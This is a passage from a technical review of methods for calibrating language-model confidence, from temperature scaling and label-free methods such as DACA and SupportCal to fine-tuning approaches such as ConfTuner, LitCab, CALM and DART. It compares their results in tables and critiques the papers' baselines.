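A temperature of 2.5 is a strong correction. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest equally, scaling lowers the 0.95 to 0.63. This large change worked on three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had sharpened the model's distributions in much the same way everywhere. The researchers mention a similar result from earlier work on gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

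They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can correct. The RLVR result above is mildly reassuring, but it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model that had to answer with a single letter. It is weak evidence about models that go through much longer reinforcement learning and write out their reasoning before answering.

### Temperatures fitted with labels

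The simplest case is a calibration set from the same task as the test questions, with the correct answers known. Luo and colleagues report results for several open models on MedMCQA and on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems:

| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | MedMCQA | 19.8% | 3.6% | 0.217 | 0.163 |
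| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | MedMCQA | 21.8% | 4.1% | 0.237 | 0.174 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat | MedMCQA | 26.6% | 1.8% | 0.311 | 0.229 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | MathQA | 32.8% | 5.2% | 0.339 | 0.213 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | MathQA | 22.2% | 4.2% | 0.257 | 0.196 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | MathQA | 30.7% | 3.5% | 0.318 | 0.212 |

Scaling with a single temperature reduced the ECE by between 81% and 93%. The Brier scores also fell, so the improvement was not just an artifact of how ECE bins predictions. The paper calls the labelled fit on MathQA an "oracle", so those figures may be slightly optimistic, although a single parameter can't overfit much on a large dataset.

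The results on MMLU look worse, but the samples for each subject were small. After labelled scaling, the average ECE over the 57 subjects was still between 8.3% and 9.7% for all 11 models. The researchers fitted a separate temperature for each subject, using an average of 27 of MMLU's roughly 1,500 validation questions for the fit and about 250 of its roughly 14,000 test questions for the test.

With so few test questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a substantial ECE. Suppose such a model answers 150 questions, with 25 in each of six confidence bins between 0.4 and 1. Accuracy in each bin will differ from confidence by chance, and the ECE averages the absolute differences, so they don't cancel out. The expected ECE is about 6.6%. Much of the 8% or 9% that remained on MMLU may therefore be noise, so the results don't show that temperature scaling works half as well on MMLU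 as on MedMCQA.

### CalArena: nineteen corrections compared

These experiments compare few methods. The widest comparison of post-hoc methods is CalArena, the benchmark by Berta and colleagues, which contains no language models. Each of its experiments pairs a trained classifier with a dataset:

| Benchmark | Classifiers | Datasets | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tabular, two classes | 8 | 104 | 832 |
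| Classical tabular, more classes | 8 | 65 | 520 |
| Advanced tabular, two classes | 11 | 30 | 314 |
| Advanced tabular, more classes | 11 | 8 | 84 |
| Images, two classes | 9 | 3 | 13 |
| Images, more classes | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The classical tabular models include logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. The advanced tabular models are recent neural networks, several of them pre-trained on many tables. The image models range from older convolutional networks to vision transformers.

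For two-class problems, the researchers compared 19 corrections. They fitted each one on a classifier's validation predictions and measured how much it lowered the Brier score on the test set. A method's win rate is the share of competitors it beats, averaged over experiments. The uncorrected classifier counts as a competitor.

Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the log-odds and beta calibration had the best average win rates. All three are logistic functions of the log-probabilities. Spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve with a penalty for bending, came fourth. Smooth functions generally did better than bins. Centred isotonic regression, for instance, beat ordinary isotonic regression, which fits a step function.

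How much any correction helped depended heavily on the classifier. On the classical tabular models, the best correction had a win rate of about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for the uncorrected classifier, so correcting was barely worthwhile. On images, Platt scaling had a win rate above 0.8, while the uncorrected classifier's was below 0.2. The Brier score also fell much more on images, by 0.034 with Platt scaling. Quadratic scaling lowered it by about 0.004 on the classical tabular models and by 0.003 on the advanced ones, but the margins of error were larger than these reductions.

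Temperature scaling was a middling method for two-class problems, ranking eleventh on both tabular benchmarks and twelfth on images by average reduction in Brier score, possibly because it has no intercept. A probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature, so the method can't correct a classifier that predicts one class too often.

With more than two classes, structured matrix scaling, the version with a penalty, ranked first overall, with a win rate close to 0.95 on images. Structured vector scaling and ordinary vector scaling followed. Calibrating each class separately and then rescaling the results to add up to 1 was competitive only with few classes. Spline calibration used this way beat structured matrix scaling on datasets with three classes, but fell behind as the researchers added datasets with four, five and six classes.

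On ImageNet, the researchers left out matrix scaling because it would have needed about a million parameters. Ensemble temperature scaling, which takes a weighted average of the scaled probabilities, the original ones and a uniform distribution, performed best. Plain temperature scaling also did well, while most methods that treat each class separately made the predictions worse.

General-purpose boosted trees that took the original probabilities as inputs usually performed worse than these specialised functions. One boosted-tree method, CatBoost, improved when the researchers made its trees shallower, and again when they required the corrected probability to rise with the original one.

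To separate the effect of rounding from that of the constant lost in converting logits to log-probabilities, Berta and colleagues fitted corrections on raw logits, on logits with the constant removed, and on log-probabilities stored with limited precision. For temperature scaling, all three gave the same Brier score to the fifth decimal. Vector scaling did poorly on raw ImageNet logits because of the constant, since rounding changed the Brier score by less than 0.001 on average.

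How far the rankings apply to language models is uncertain. An overconfident language model resembles the image classifiers more than the tabular ones, because it has a large error to correct. Four answer options are also few enough for matrix scaling. Yet when Luo and colleagues tried vector and matrix scaling with labels on MedMCQA, neither was noticeably better than a single temperature. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a Brier score of 0.162 with both methods and 0.163 with a single temperature, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had 0.174 with all three. Vector and matrix scaling could have corrected a preference for a particular answer letter, but evidently any such preference was too small to matter here, or the order of the options varied too little between questions for it to show up.

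### Fitting a temperature without labels

Labels can be expensive, especially when only a doctor or a mathematician can supply them. Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment, or DACA, is Luo and colleagues' method for doing without them. It uses the base model's probabilities as the target in place of the correct answers. For each unlabelled question, let $p_k$ be the base model's probability for option $k$, and $q_k(T)$ the post-trained model's probability at temperature $T$. DACA chooses the temperature that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

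$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k(T)}$$

averaged over the questions on which both models choose the same option. It ignores all other questions.

To see why, suppose the post-trained model's chosen option always has a logit 4 higher than each of the other three, so its confidence is always 0.948. On 80% of the questions, the base model chooses the same option and gives it a probability of 0.8, and that option is right 80% of the time. On the remaining 20%, the base model chooses a different option, giving it a probability of 0.4 and the post-trained model's choice 0.2. Post-training has improved the model's answers to these questions, and it gets 60% of them right. Its overall accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.76$.

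Because the logits have the same pattern on every question, the best temperature makes the model's confidence equal the average probability that the base model gives to its choices, unless that average is below 0.25:

| Questions used for the fit | Fitted temperature | Confidence | Difference from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.16 | 0.68 | 8 points too low |
| Agreements only | 1.61 | 0.80 | 4 points too high |
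| Disagreements only | Infinite | 0.25 | 51 points too low |

When the two models disagree, the base model gives the post-trained model's answer a low probability, even though that answer may be correct. The low probability makes the post-trained model look overconfident, so the fit raises the temperature for all questions. Luo and colleagues saw this with Yi-1.5-9B-Chat on two MMLU subjects, where the temperature kept rising throughout the optimisation when they fitted it only on disagreements.

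They state a stronger result than they prove, however. According to their proposition, the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's choice a probability below $1/K$. This is true for two options but can fail with more. Take post-trained logits of 4, 3, 0 and 0, and base probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The first option's 0.2 is below 0.25, yet the best temperature is about 3.6, because the base model's favourite is the post-trained model's close second. The correct condition for a finite temperature, which follows from a later theorem in *SupportCal*, is

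$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k z_k > \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k$$

The base model must put more probability on options with high post-trained logits than a uniform guess would. The sums are 2.6 and 1.75 in the counterexample, and 0.8 and 1 for the disagreements in the earlier example. The practical point still holds, since even 3.6 is a high temperature.

DACA needs log-probabilities for all the answer options from both the target model and a base model that the user can run. It reduced the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on MMLU from 23.7% to 8.6%, compared with 9.7% for temperature scaling with labels. The Brier score fell from 0.235 to 0.154, compared with 0.159 with labels.

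Across the 11 models tested on MMLU, labelled scaling had the lower ECE for seven and DACA, which uses no labels, for four. DACA may have won in those cases because labelled scaling had only about 27 questions per subject. Each label is also a noisy guide to a probability, since it records only right or wrong, whereas the base model supplies a full set of probabilities for every question. Labelled scaling might have done better with one temperature fitted on all 1,500 labelled questions. On MedMCQA, where the fit could use far more questions, the two methods were practically equal, with an ECE of 3.5% for DACA and 3.6% for labelled scaling on Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

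On MathQA with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, DACA had a lower ECE than the labelled fit (2.8% against 5.2%) but a worse Brier score (0.220 against 0.213). The same happened with the 32-billion-parameter model. Both methods apply a single temperature to the same logits, so the labelled fit evidently gave the better temperature, and DACA's lower ECE is no reason to prefer it.

Restricting the fit to questions where the two models agree introduces two errors. Agreement is some evidence that the answer is right, so a base model that is calibrated over all questions will tend to be underconfident on the agreed ones, which pushes the fitted temperature up. But agreed questions are also easier than the rest, which makes the fitted temperature too low for the whole set, as in the invented example. Because these errors work in opposite directions, they may partly cancel. This could help explain why DACA does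 so well, but the cancellation isn't guaranteed.

The method did much worse on open-ended questions. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Luo and colleagues used a version of P(True) as the confidence. DACA cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 31.0% to 5.2%, which the paper presents as a success. But the corrected confidences had a Brier score of 0.252 and a log loss of 0.698, slightly worse than the 0.250 and 0.693 that a constant confidence of 50% would have scored. All six models tested did worse than this constant on both measures, and one still had an ECE of 25% after the correction.

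Kadavath and colleagues may have found the reason three years earlier. Without solved examples in the prompt, their base models' P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. A temperature that matches a post-trained model to such a reference will flatten its confidence to about 50% too. The ECE can then be low if accuracy is also near 50%, but the confidence no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

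### Using the disagreements

DACA discards the questions on which a post-trained model and its base disagree, and there can be many. *SupportCal*, by Luo and colleagues (a different Luo from DACA's first author), found a median disagreement rate of 29% on MedMCQA and 47% on MathQA. When they put these questions back into the fit a few at a time, the ECE fell at first, was lowest with roughly 40% to 60% of them included, and rose as they added the rest.

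The invented example behaves similarly. The correct confidence is 0.76, but using only the agreements gives 0.80 and using all the questions gives 0.68. Counting each disagreement as 0.3 of a question gives a temperature of 1.79 and a confidence of 0.758.

SupportCal calculates such weights without labels. For a disagreement, it first divides the base model's probability for the post-trained model's answer by the base model's highest probability:

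$$u = \frac{p_{\hat{y}}}{\max_k p_k}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the post-trained model's answer. A value near 1 means that the base model was almost undecided between the two answers, and a value near 0 means that it clearly rejected the other model's answer. The method then computes the same ratio for a few other base models of similar size and takes their average, $c$. The weight of the question is $u \times c$, while agreements keep a weight of 1. In the example, $u$ is $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. If the other base models' average is 0.6, the weight is 0.3, which is close to ideal.

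That is partly because the example's numbers are convenient. The ideal weight depends on how often the post-trained model is right when the two disagree, which the method doesn't measure. SupportCal chooses the other base models by trying every combination of a given size and keeping the one that gives the post-trained model's answers the most support on average. This favors base models that agree with the model being corrected, and models trained on similar text may well share its mistakes.

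The results were nevertheless better than DACA's. On MedMCQA, the average ECE over 12 post-trained models fell from 6.65% with DACA to 5.07% with two additional base models, and using four made no further difference. On MathQA, it fell from 7.79% to 5.70% over seven models with one additional base model. SupportCal had the lower ECE in nearly every case, but the size of the gain varied:

| Model (MedMCQA) | Uncorrected ECE | DACA | SupportCal, two additional models |
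|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.4% | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.0% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30.1% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.2% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.1% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20.6% | 3.6% | 3.4% |

Gemma 3 4B alone accounts for a third of the average improvement on MedMCQA. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 32B, the gain was about 0.2 points, which would rarely justify running the extra models. The *SupportCal* paper also doesn't compare its method with a temperature fitted with labels, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining error a better temperature could remove.

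Methods that rely only on prompting did much worse in the same tests. Averaging Gemma 3 12B's probabilities over different orders of the answer options lowered its ECE from 38.0% to 21.3%. Asking the model to state its confidence in words and numbers gave an ECE of 42.9%, higher than with no correction.

### Methods that need more than the target's logits

Tan and colleagues' BaseCal also relies on the base model, but doesn't use a temperature. In its simpler version, BaseCal-ReEval, the base model evaluates the post-trained model's answer, and the base model's probabilities are used as the confidence. This version needs only the answer's text from the post-trained model. Because the confidence comes from a different model, the method can improve or worsen the ranking of the answers.

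The other version, BaseCal-Proj, avoids running the base model on every answer by using a learned projection from the post-trained model's hidden states instead. Neither version needs answers marked right or wrong. BaseCal-Proj is a post-hoc method, but not a logit-only one, because it requires access to the post-trained model's internals.

The same applies to two methods that vary the temperature. Adaptive Temperature Scaling (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicts a temperature for each token from the hidden states. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) trains an auxiliary model on several labeled tasks, which then estimates a temperature for a new, unlabeled task.

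| Method | Labels | Read from the target model | Other models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | From the task | Log-probabilities of the options | None |
| DACA | None | Log-probabilities of the options | One base model |
| SupportCal | None | Log-probabilities of the options | The target's own base model and several others |
| BaseCal-ReEval | None | Text of the answer | The target's own base model |
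| BaseCal-Proj | None | Hidden states | The target's own base model and a small projection |
| Adaptive Temperature Scaling | From a training set | Hidden states and logits | A small network that predicts temperatures |
| Thermometer | From other tasks | Hidden states and logits | A small network that predicts temperatures |

Access to hidden states can't reduce ECE by much on a task with labels. On MedMCQA, a single temperature fitted with labels left the three models in the earlier table with an ECE between 1.8% and 4.1%, so no method could have lowered it by more than about four further points, and some of the remaining error is noise. Hidden states may reveal a question's topic when the logits don't, as in the earlier two-topic example. Using that information would improve the Brier score and AUROC, but might not change ECE at all. Thermometer's main attraction is that it needs no labels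 for a new task.

### Base models for closed systems

DACA, SupportCal and BaseCal all assume that a suitable base model exists. Developers of many open models have published one. Owners of closed models generally don't offer theirs, so SupportCal and BaseCal can't be used on those models as described in their papers.

DACA can use an unrelated base model instead. Luo and colleagues corrected OpenAI's GPT-4o and the large open model DeepSeek-V3 on MedMCQA with three much smaller base models:

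| Base model | Its own ECE | GPT-4o after DACA | DeepSeek-V3 after DACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.5% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0% | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.4% | 7.0% | 6.7% |

Without correction, ECE was 21.2% for GPT-4o and 20.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Using any of the three base models therefore removed more than 60% of the error. The best-calibrated base model gave the best results, though the differences are small and three models are too few to establish a trend. GPT-4o's Brier score also improved, from 0.216 to 0.148 with Gemma-3-12B.

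The remaining 7% is similar to what DACA left on the same dataset for three post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B, with their own base model as the reference. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also paired with their own base models, it left less than 4%. The weaker reference model used for GPT-4o may explain the difference. GPT-4o is more accurate than a base model with 12 billion parameters, so when the two agree, the small model's confidence understates the chance that the answer is right. The fitted temperature would then be too high. If so, the problem should get worse as closed models improve and the small base model stays the same. The paper doesn't report a result for GPT-4o with a temperature fitted on labels, which would show how much better a single temperature could have done.

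Both models date from 2024, and a small base model has some of the knowledge tested by MedMCQA, a multiple-choice exam. On questions that the base model can't answer, its probabilities would be close to uniform, and its few agreements with the closed model would be mostly chance. A user with a few hundred labelled questions would probably do better to fit the temperature on those. DACA on a closed model also requires the log-probabilities of the answer options, so it can't be used with an API that returns only text.

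## Supervised fine-tuning compared with post-hoc scaling

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples so that its confidence matches its accuracy more closely. Unlike post-hoc scaling, it can use information that the logits don't show. In the earlier example with two topics, temperature scaling gave every answer a confidence of 80%. If the hidden states reveal the topic, a fine-tuned model can learn to give 95% on one and 65% on the other, which improves the Brier score. The ECE is zero in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this improvement.

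A study may report a large fall in ECE after fine-tuning that fitting one parameter would also have achieved. For a fair comparison, researchers must fit the post-hoc correction on labelled answers from the same task and apply it to both the original and the fine-tuned model. Any remaining difference is likely to come from better discrimination or better answers, because rescaling has removed the general overconfidence from both models.

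### Learning from graded answers

The simplest training data are the model's own answers, each labeled right or wrong. Given a question and the model's answer, training adjusts the model's weights until the probability it assigns to "correct" fits the labels. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues trained models on graded answers in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024). With log loss, this is the same regression as Platt scaling, on the same kind of labels, but with far more inputs and parameters. Platt scaling fits two parameters to one score, while LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's layers and leaves the original weights fixed, fits about 3.4 million in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at a common setting.

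Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the idea to verbalised confidence. The model answers a question and then writes a number from 0 to $N$, where $N$ is 100 or 9. Just before it writes the number, it has a probability $q_i$ for each possible value $i$. ConfTuner trains on the "tokenised Brier score", which is the squared error of each value weighted by the probability of writing it:

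$$\ell(q, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

As before, $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model would write "90" with probability 0.7 and "50" with probability 0.3. If the answer is wrong, the loss is $0.7 \times 0.81 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.642$. If it is right, the loss is 0.082.

To see why the loss is proper, let $\eta$ be the true probability that the answer is correct. The expected squared error from writing $i$ is

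$$\eta\left(1-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2 + (1-\eta)\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{i}{N}-\eta\right)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$$

This error is smallest for the value closest to $\eta$. The expected loss is the average of these errors weighted by $q_i$, so it is lowest when all the weight is on that value. If $\eta$ is 0.667 and $N$ is 100, the model minimizes its expected loss by writing "67" every time.

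Ordinary training on example text would not have this property. Suppose the examples ended in "100" after every correct answer and "0" after every wrong one. Log loss on the next token would teach a model with a 60% chance of being right to write "100" with probability 0.6 and "0" with probability 0.4. A user who takes the most likely token would always see "100". Under the tokenised Brier score, mixing the two answers this way has an expected loss of 0.48, compared with 0.24 for always writing "60".

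### ConfTuner's gains in calibration and discrimination

Li and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers usually require several steps of reasoning. They tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and on four other datasets, including school mathematics and trivia. The table gives averages over the five datasets, before and after training.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Task accuracy |
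|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 | 56.7% → 56.1% |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 | 53.9% → 53.3% |

ConfTuner improved calibration and discrimination but slightly reduced accuracy. LACIE, an earlier fine-tuning method in the same tests, lowered accuracy more, from 74% to 54% for the Llama model on trivia questions.

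The main comparisons were with prompting and other fine-tuning methods, so they meet neither condition of a fair test. Li and colleagues write that existing calibration methods can't be used directly on verbalised confidence. But Platt scaling and isotonic regression need only a confidence score for each answer and a label marking it right or wrong, and the 2,000 training questions provide both.

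This omission matters a lot for the Qwen result. Fine-tuning on HotpotQA reduced the model's ECE on that dataset only from 0.631 to 0.421. The fine-tuned model answered 29% of the questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 29% would have had an ECE near zero. A proper loss guarantees the right confidence only at its minimum, and this training evidently stopped far from it. Platt scaling could have removed most of the remaining error by shifting all the confidences down.

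The AUROC results are better evidence for fine-tuning, since no increasing function of the original confidence could have produced them. On HotpotQA, AUROC rose from 0.688 to 0.738 for the Llama model and from 0.520 to 0.791 for Ministral. However, verbalised confidence is a weak baseline because models tend to repeat a few numbers, and the resulting ties pull AUROC towards 0.5. The probabilities that the original model assigned to its answers would be a stricter baseline. Li and colleagues did compare the fine-tuned Llama model with the original model's P(True) and found ConfTuner better on ECE and AUROC.

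In another experiment, they froze the Llama model and trained only a linear layer that read its last hidden state. When they initialised this layer with the model's output weights, it reached an average AUROC of 0.656 and an ECE of 0.131. This is over three-quarters of ConfTuner's improvement in AUROC over the original verbalised confidence, which suggests that the model's internal state already contained much of the information about which answers were right. Fine-tuning all the layers raised the AUROC a little further.

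The same training also works on another model's answers. The Llama model learned to rate the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628. GPT-4o's own stated confidence had an ECE of 0.164 and an AUROC of 0.595.

### LitCab's single trained layer

LitCab, an earlier method, is a compromise between the two approaches. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, leave the language model frozen and train one linear layer that reads its last hidden state $h_t$ and adds a correction to the logits $z_t$ at each token:

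$$z_t' = z_t + W h_t + b$$

For Llama2-7B, which has 4,096 numbers in each hidden state and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, LitCab's layer has about 131 million parameters, just under 2% of the model. The confidence in an answer is the geometric mean of its corrected token probabilities. LitCab only scores answers that the original model has already written, so it can't affect task accuracy.

Training compares a correct answer $y$ with incorrect ones $y'$ to the same question $x$, using the loss

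$$\sum_{y'} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 + \hat p(y' \mid x) - \hat p(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

where $\hat p$ is the corrected confidence. Confidences lie between 0 and 1, so the expression inside the maximum is never negative. The loss therefore keeps falling until correct answers have a confidence of 1 and incorrect ones 0. It is not a proper scoring rule, and any improvement in calibration depends on the layer's limited ability to separate the answers and on when training stops.

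Liu and colleagues compared LitCab with temperature scaling and also combined the two. Averaging their results for Llama2-7B over five datasets of short answers gives the following:

| Method | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy of the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.118 | 0.206 | 45.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.112 | 0.210 | 45.1% |
| LitCab | 0.089 | 0.199 | 45.0% |
| LitCab and temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.196 | 45.0% |

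LitCab still has the better Brier score after temperature scaling of both models, but the last column, a rough measure of discrimination, is the same throughout. Other measures were more favourable to LitCab on some datasets. On TriviaQA, for example, a user who wanted 60% accuracy could keep 20% of the answers with LitCab and 11% without it. LitCab's layer could have reordered the answers, but on average it mostly lowered the ECE, which a post-hoc function can also do.

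The temperature baseline was weak as well. Liu and colleagues seem to have fitted the temperature to the wording of reference answers rather than to whether the model's own answers were correct, and on TruthfulQA it raised the Brier score from 0.218 to 0.240. For paragraphs, they fitted it only on correct claims. Fitting without any errors in the data tends to make the model more confident, and when Llama2-7B wrote biographies, temperature scaling increased the ECE from 0.169 to 0.246. LitCab's advantage on paragraphs is therefore not evidence that it would beat a properly fitted temperature.

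### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) proposes calibration-aware fine-tuning, or CFT, for models that have become overconfident in post-training. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, reran CFT with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\, c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$$

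where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual log loss on the correct answer and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$ pushes the confidence in each bin towards the bin's accuracy.

The tests used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and MCQA, a mixture of four multiple-choice datasets that includes MMLU and MedMCQA. Training with CFT on questions from the same mixture raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points, but every model then had an ECE of about 0.24, which was higher than before training for three of the four. This pattern is common when a model trains repeatedly on a few thousand examples, because log loss keeps pushing up the probability of answers the model already gets right.

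This may not be a fair test of CFT. Jin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $c$ to 0.001, so unless the calibration term is large, it makes up only about a thousandth of the loss. The choice probably doesn't reflect bias against the method, since the two papers share several authors, including Xiao.

Jin and colleagues didn't rescale the fine-tuned models. On Mistral-7B, CFT gave 67.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.245, while temperature scaling of the original model gave 59.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.056. Fitting a temperature to the CFT model would keep the extra seven points of accuracy and could remove much of the overconfidence.

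### CALM's two objectives

Jin and colleagues' own method, CALM, trains the model and a generalised temperature together. In place of one temperature it has a multiplier and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, which the equations below call $\alpha$ (unrelated to CFT's weight). Its two objectives are nested:

$$\max_{\alpha}\; \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x \in V} H\bigl(f_{\alpha,\theta(\alpha)}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

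$$\theta(\alpha) \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y) \in S} \log f_{\alpha,\theta}(y \mid x)$$

Here $f$ is the model's predicted distribution, $H$ is its entropy, $\theta$ are the trained weights, $S$ is the training set and $V$ is a separate set of unlabeled inputs. The inner objective is to fit the answers, and the outer one is to find the multipliers and offsets that leave the predictions as uncertain as possible.

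Solving this exactly would take too much computation for a language model, so in each round the algorithm takes 20 training steps on a copy of the model to estimate how much better the weights could fit the data. It then moves the weights and $\alpha$ in a direction that raises entropy while keeping the fit close to its estimated best.

The design has a theoretical weakness because the outer objective favors high entropy, which isn't the same as calibration, and has no term to keep entropy from rising past the right level. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the outer objective would have no effect, because the model could adjust its own logits to compensate for any multipliers and offsets and reach the same best-fitting probabilities, with the same entropy. CALM's effect must therefore depend on the limits of its training, such as the small number of steps. How closely its confidence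 matches accuracy also depends on tuning. Jin and colleagues tried several learning rates for each model and chose the combination with the lowest ECE among those that kept accuracy above 80% of its original value.

CALM and temperature scaling were tested in two settings, one with training or calibration data from MCQA and the other with data from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses. All the figures below are ECEs on MCQA test questions.

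| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature, MCQA | CALM, MCQA | Temperature, Alpaca | CALM, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.175 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.086 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.253 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

When both methods used MCQA, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CALM on all four models. It needed no more than 1,000 labelled questions, and it also beat the versions of CALM trained on Alpaca. The claim that CALM goes beyond post-hoc scaling therefore depends on cases where the user has no labels from the task.

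In that case CALM was better on three models out of four, but Alpaca is a strange dataset for fitting a temperature for multiple-choice questions. The best temperature for the Llama model was 2.18 on MCQA and 0.53 on Alpaca, so the Alpaca fit made an overconfident model more confident. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that temperatures don't transfer between domains, but the change of task could equally explain it. They mention a multiple-choice version of Alpaca in which A is always correct and the other options are trivially wrong. If they also used it to fit the temperature, one would expect a value below 1, because the model would get nearly every question right.

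Calibration from fine-tuning can also depend on the training data. When Li and colleagues used ConfTuner to train the Llama model on school mathematics instead of HotpotQA, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231 rather than 0.041.

CALM's results also varied between training runs. Over three random seeds with Alpaca, the ECE was 0.149 ± 0.121 for Mistral and 0.110 ± 0.085 for Llama, while the other two models varied by only 0.002. Mistral's ECE fell, but its accuracy also fell, from 59.8% to 51.6%. After training on MCQA, CALM raised accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points, less than CFT did. Jin and colleagues report neither AUROC nor Brier scores, so we can't tell from their results whether CALM separates right answers from wrong ones better than the original model does.

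For open-ended questions, the models were trained on one trivia dataset, PopQA, and tested on another, TriviaQA, using agreement among 20 sampled answers as the confidence. The average ECE was 0.067 for CALM, 0.085 for the original models and 0.111 for the best version of CFT. No post-hoc method was tested for comparison. The test used only 300 questions. At that size, with confidences spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of nearly 0.06 on average, so noise may account for much of the difference.

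### LoRA, DART and steering

*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) comes closest to meeting both conditions. It starts from the idea that an ambiguous question should lower a model's confidence. Nikas et al. took 907 pairs of an ambiguous sentence and a clearer version, such as "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are married to each other". For each of four types of ambiguity, they averaged the differences between the hidden states of the two versions to get a direction associated with that type.

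Steering uses these directions without any training. It adds a multiple of one direction to the model's hidden states while the model is answering. DART is a form of LoRA training that uses the directions as a constraint. Its loss for example $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE},i} + \lambda_i\,\bigl\lVert (I-P)(h_i - h_{0,i})\bigr\rVert^2$$

where $h_{0,i}$ and $h_i$ are the hidden states before and after training, $P$ projects onto the space of the four ambiguity directions, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the model gives the correct answer. The second term penalises any change to the hidden state outside that space. If the model already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95, the log loss has a weight of only 0.05, so training has little reason to make the model still more confident.

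Nikas and colleagues tested seven models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, TruthfulQA and AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions, many of which can be read in more than one way. They measured calibration with smECE, a version of ECE that uses smoothing instead of bins, and used AUC-EURO to score how useful the confidences are for making decisions, relative to an oracle. The results below are for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on AmbigQA, with the average token probability as the confidence. F1 measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the reference.

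| Method | smECE | AUC-EURO | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| LoRA | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

LoRA accounts for nearly all the improvement. One reason may be that the training data teaches the model to divide its probability among several answers. If a question had three readings, the model trained on an answer to each, with a third of the weight. DART lowered the smECE further but left AUC-EURO almost unchanged and lost some of LoRA's gain in F1. A small post-hoc correction might also lower calibration error without improving decisions. Steering helped much less and made the answers worse.

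The original model's smECE is high, at 0.543, but there was little reason to expect its average token probability to match its accuracy. The model matched a reference exactly on 43% of the questions, so a constant confidence of 43% would have had almost no calibration error. The table alone can't show how much fine-tuning adds to a post-hoc correction.

### Which gains survive post-hoc calibration

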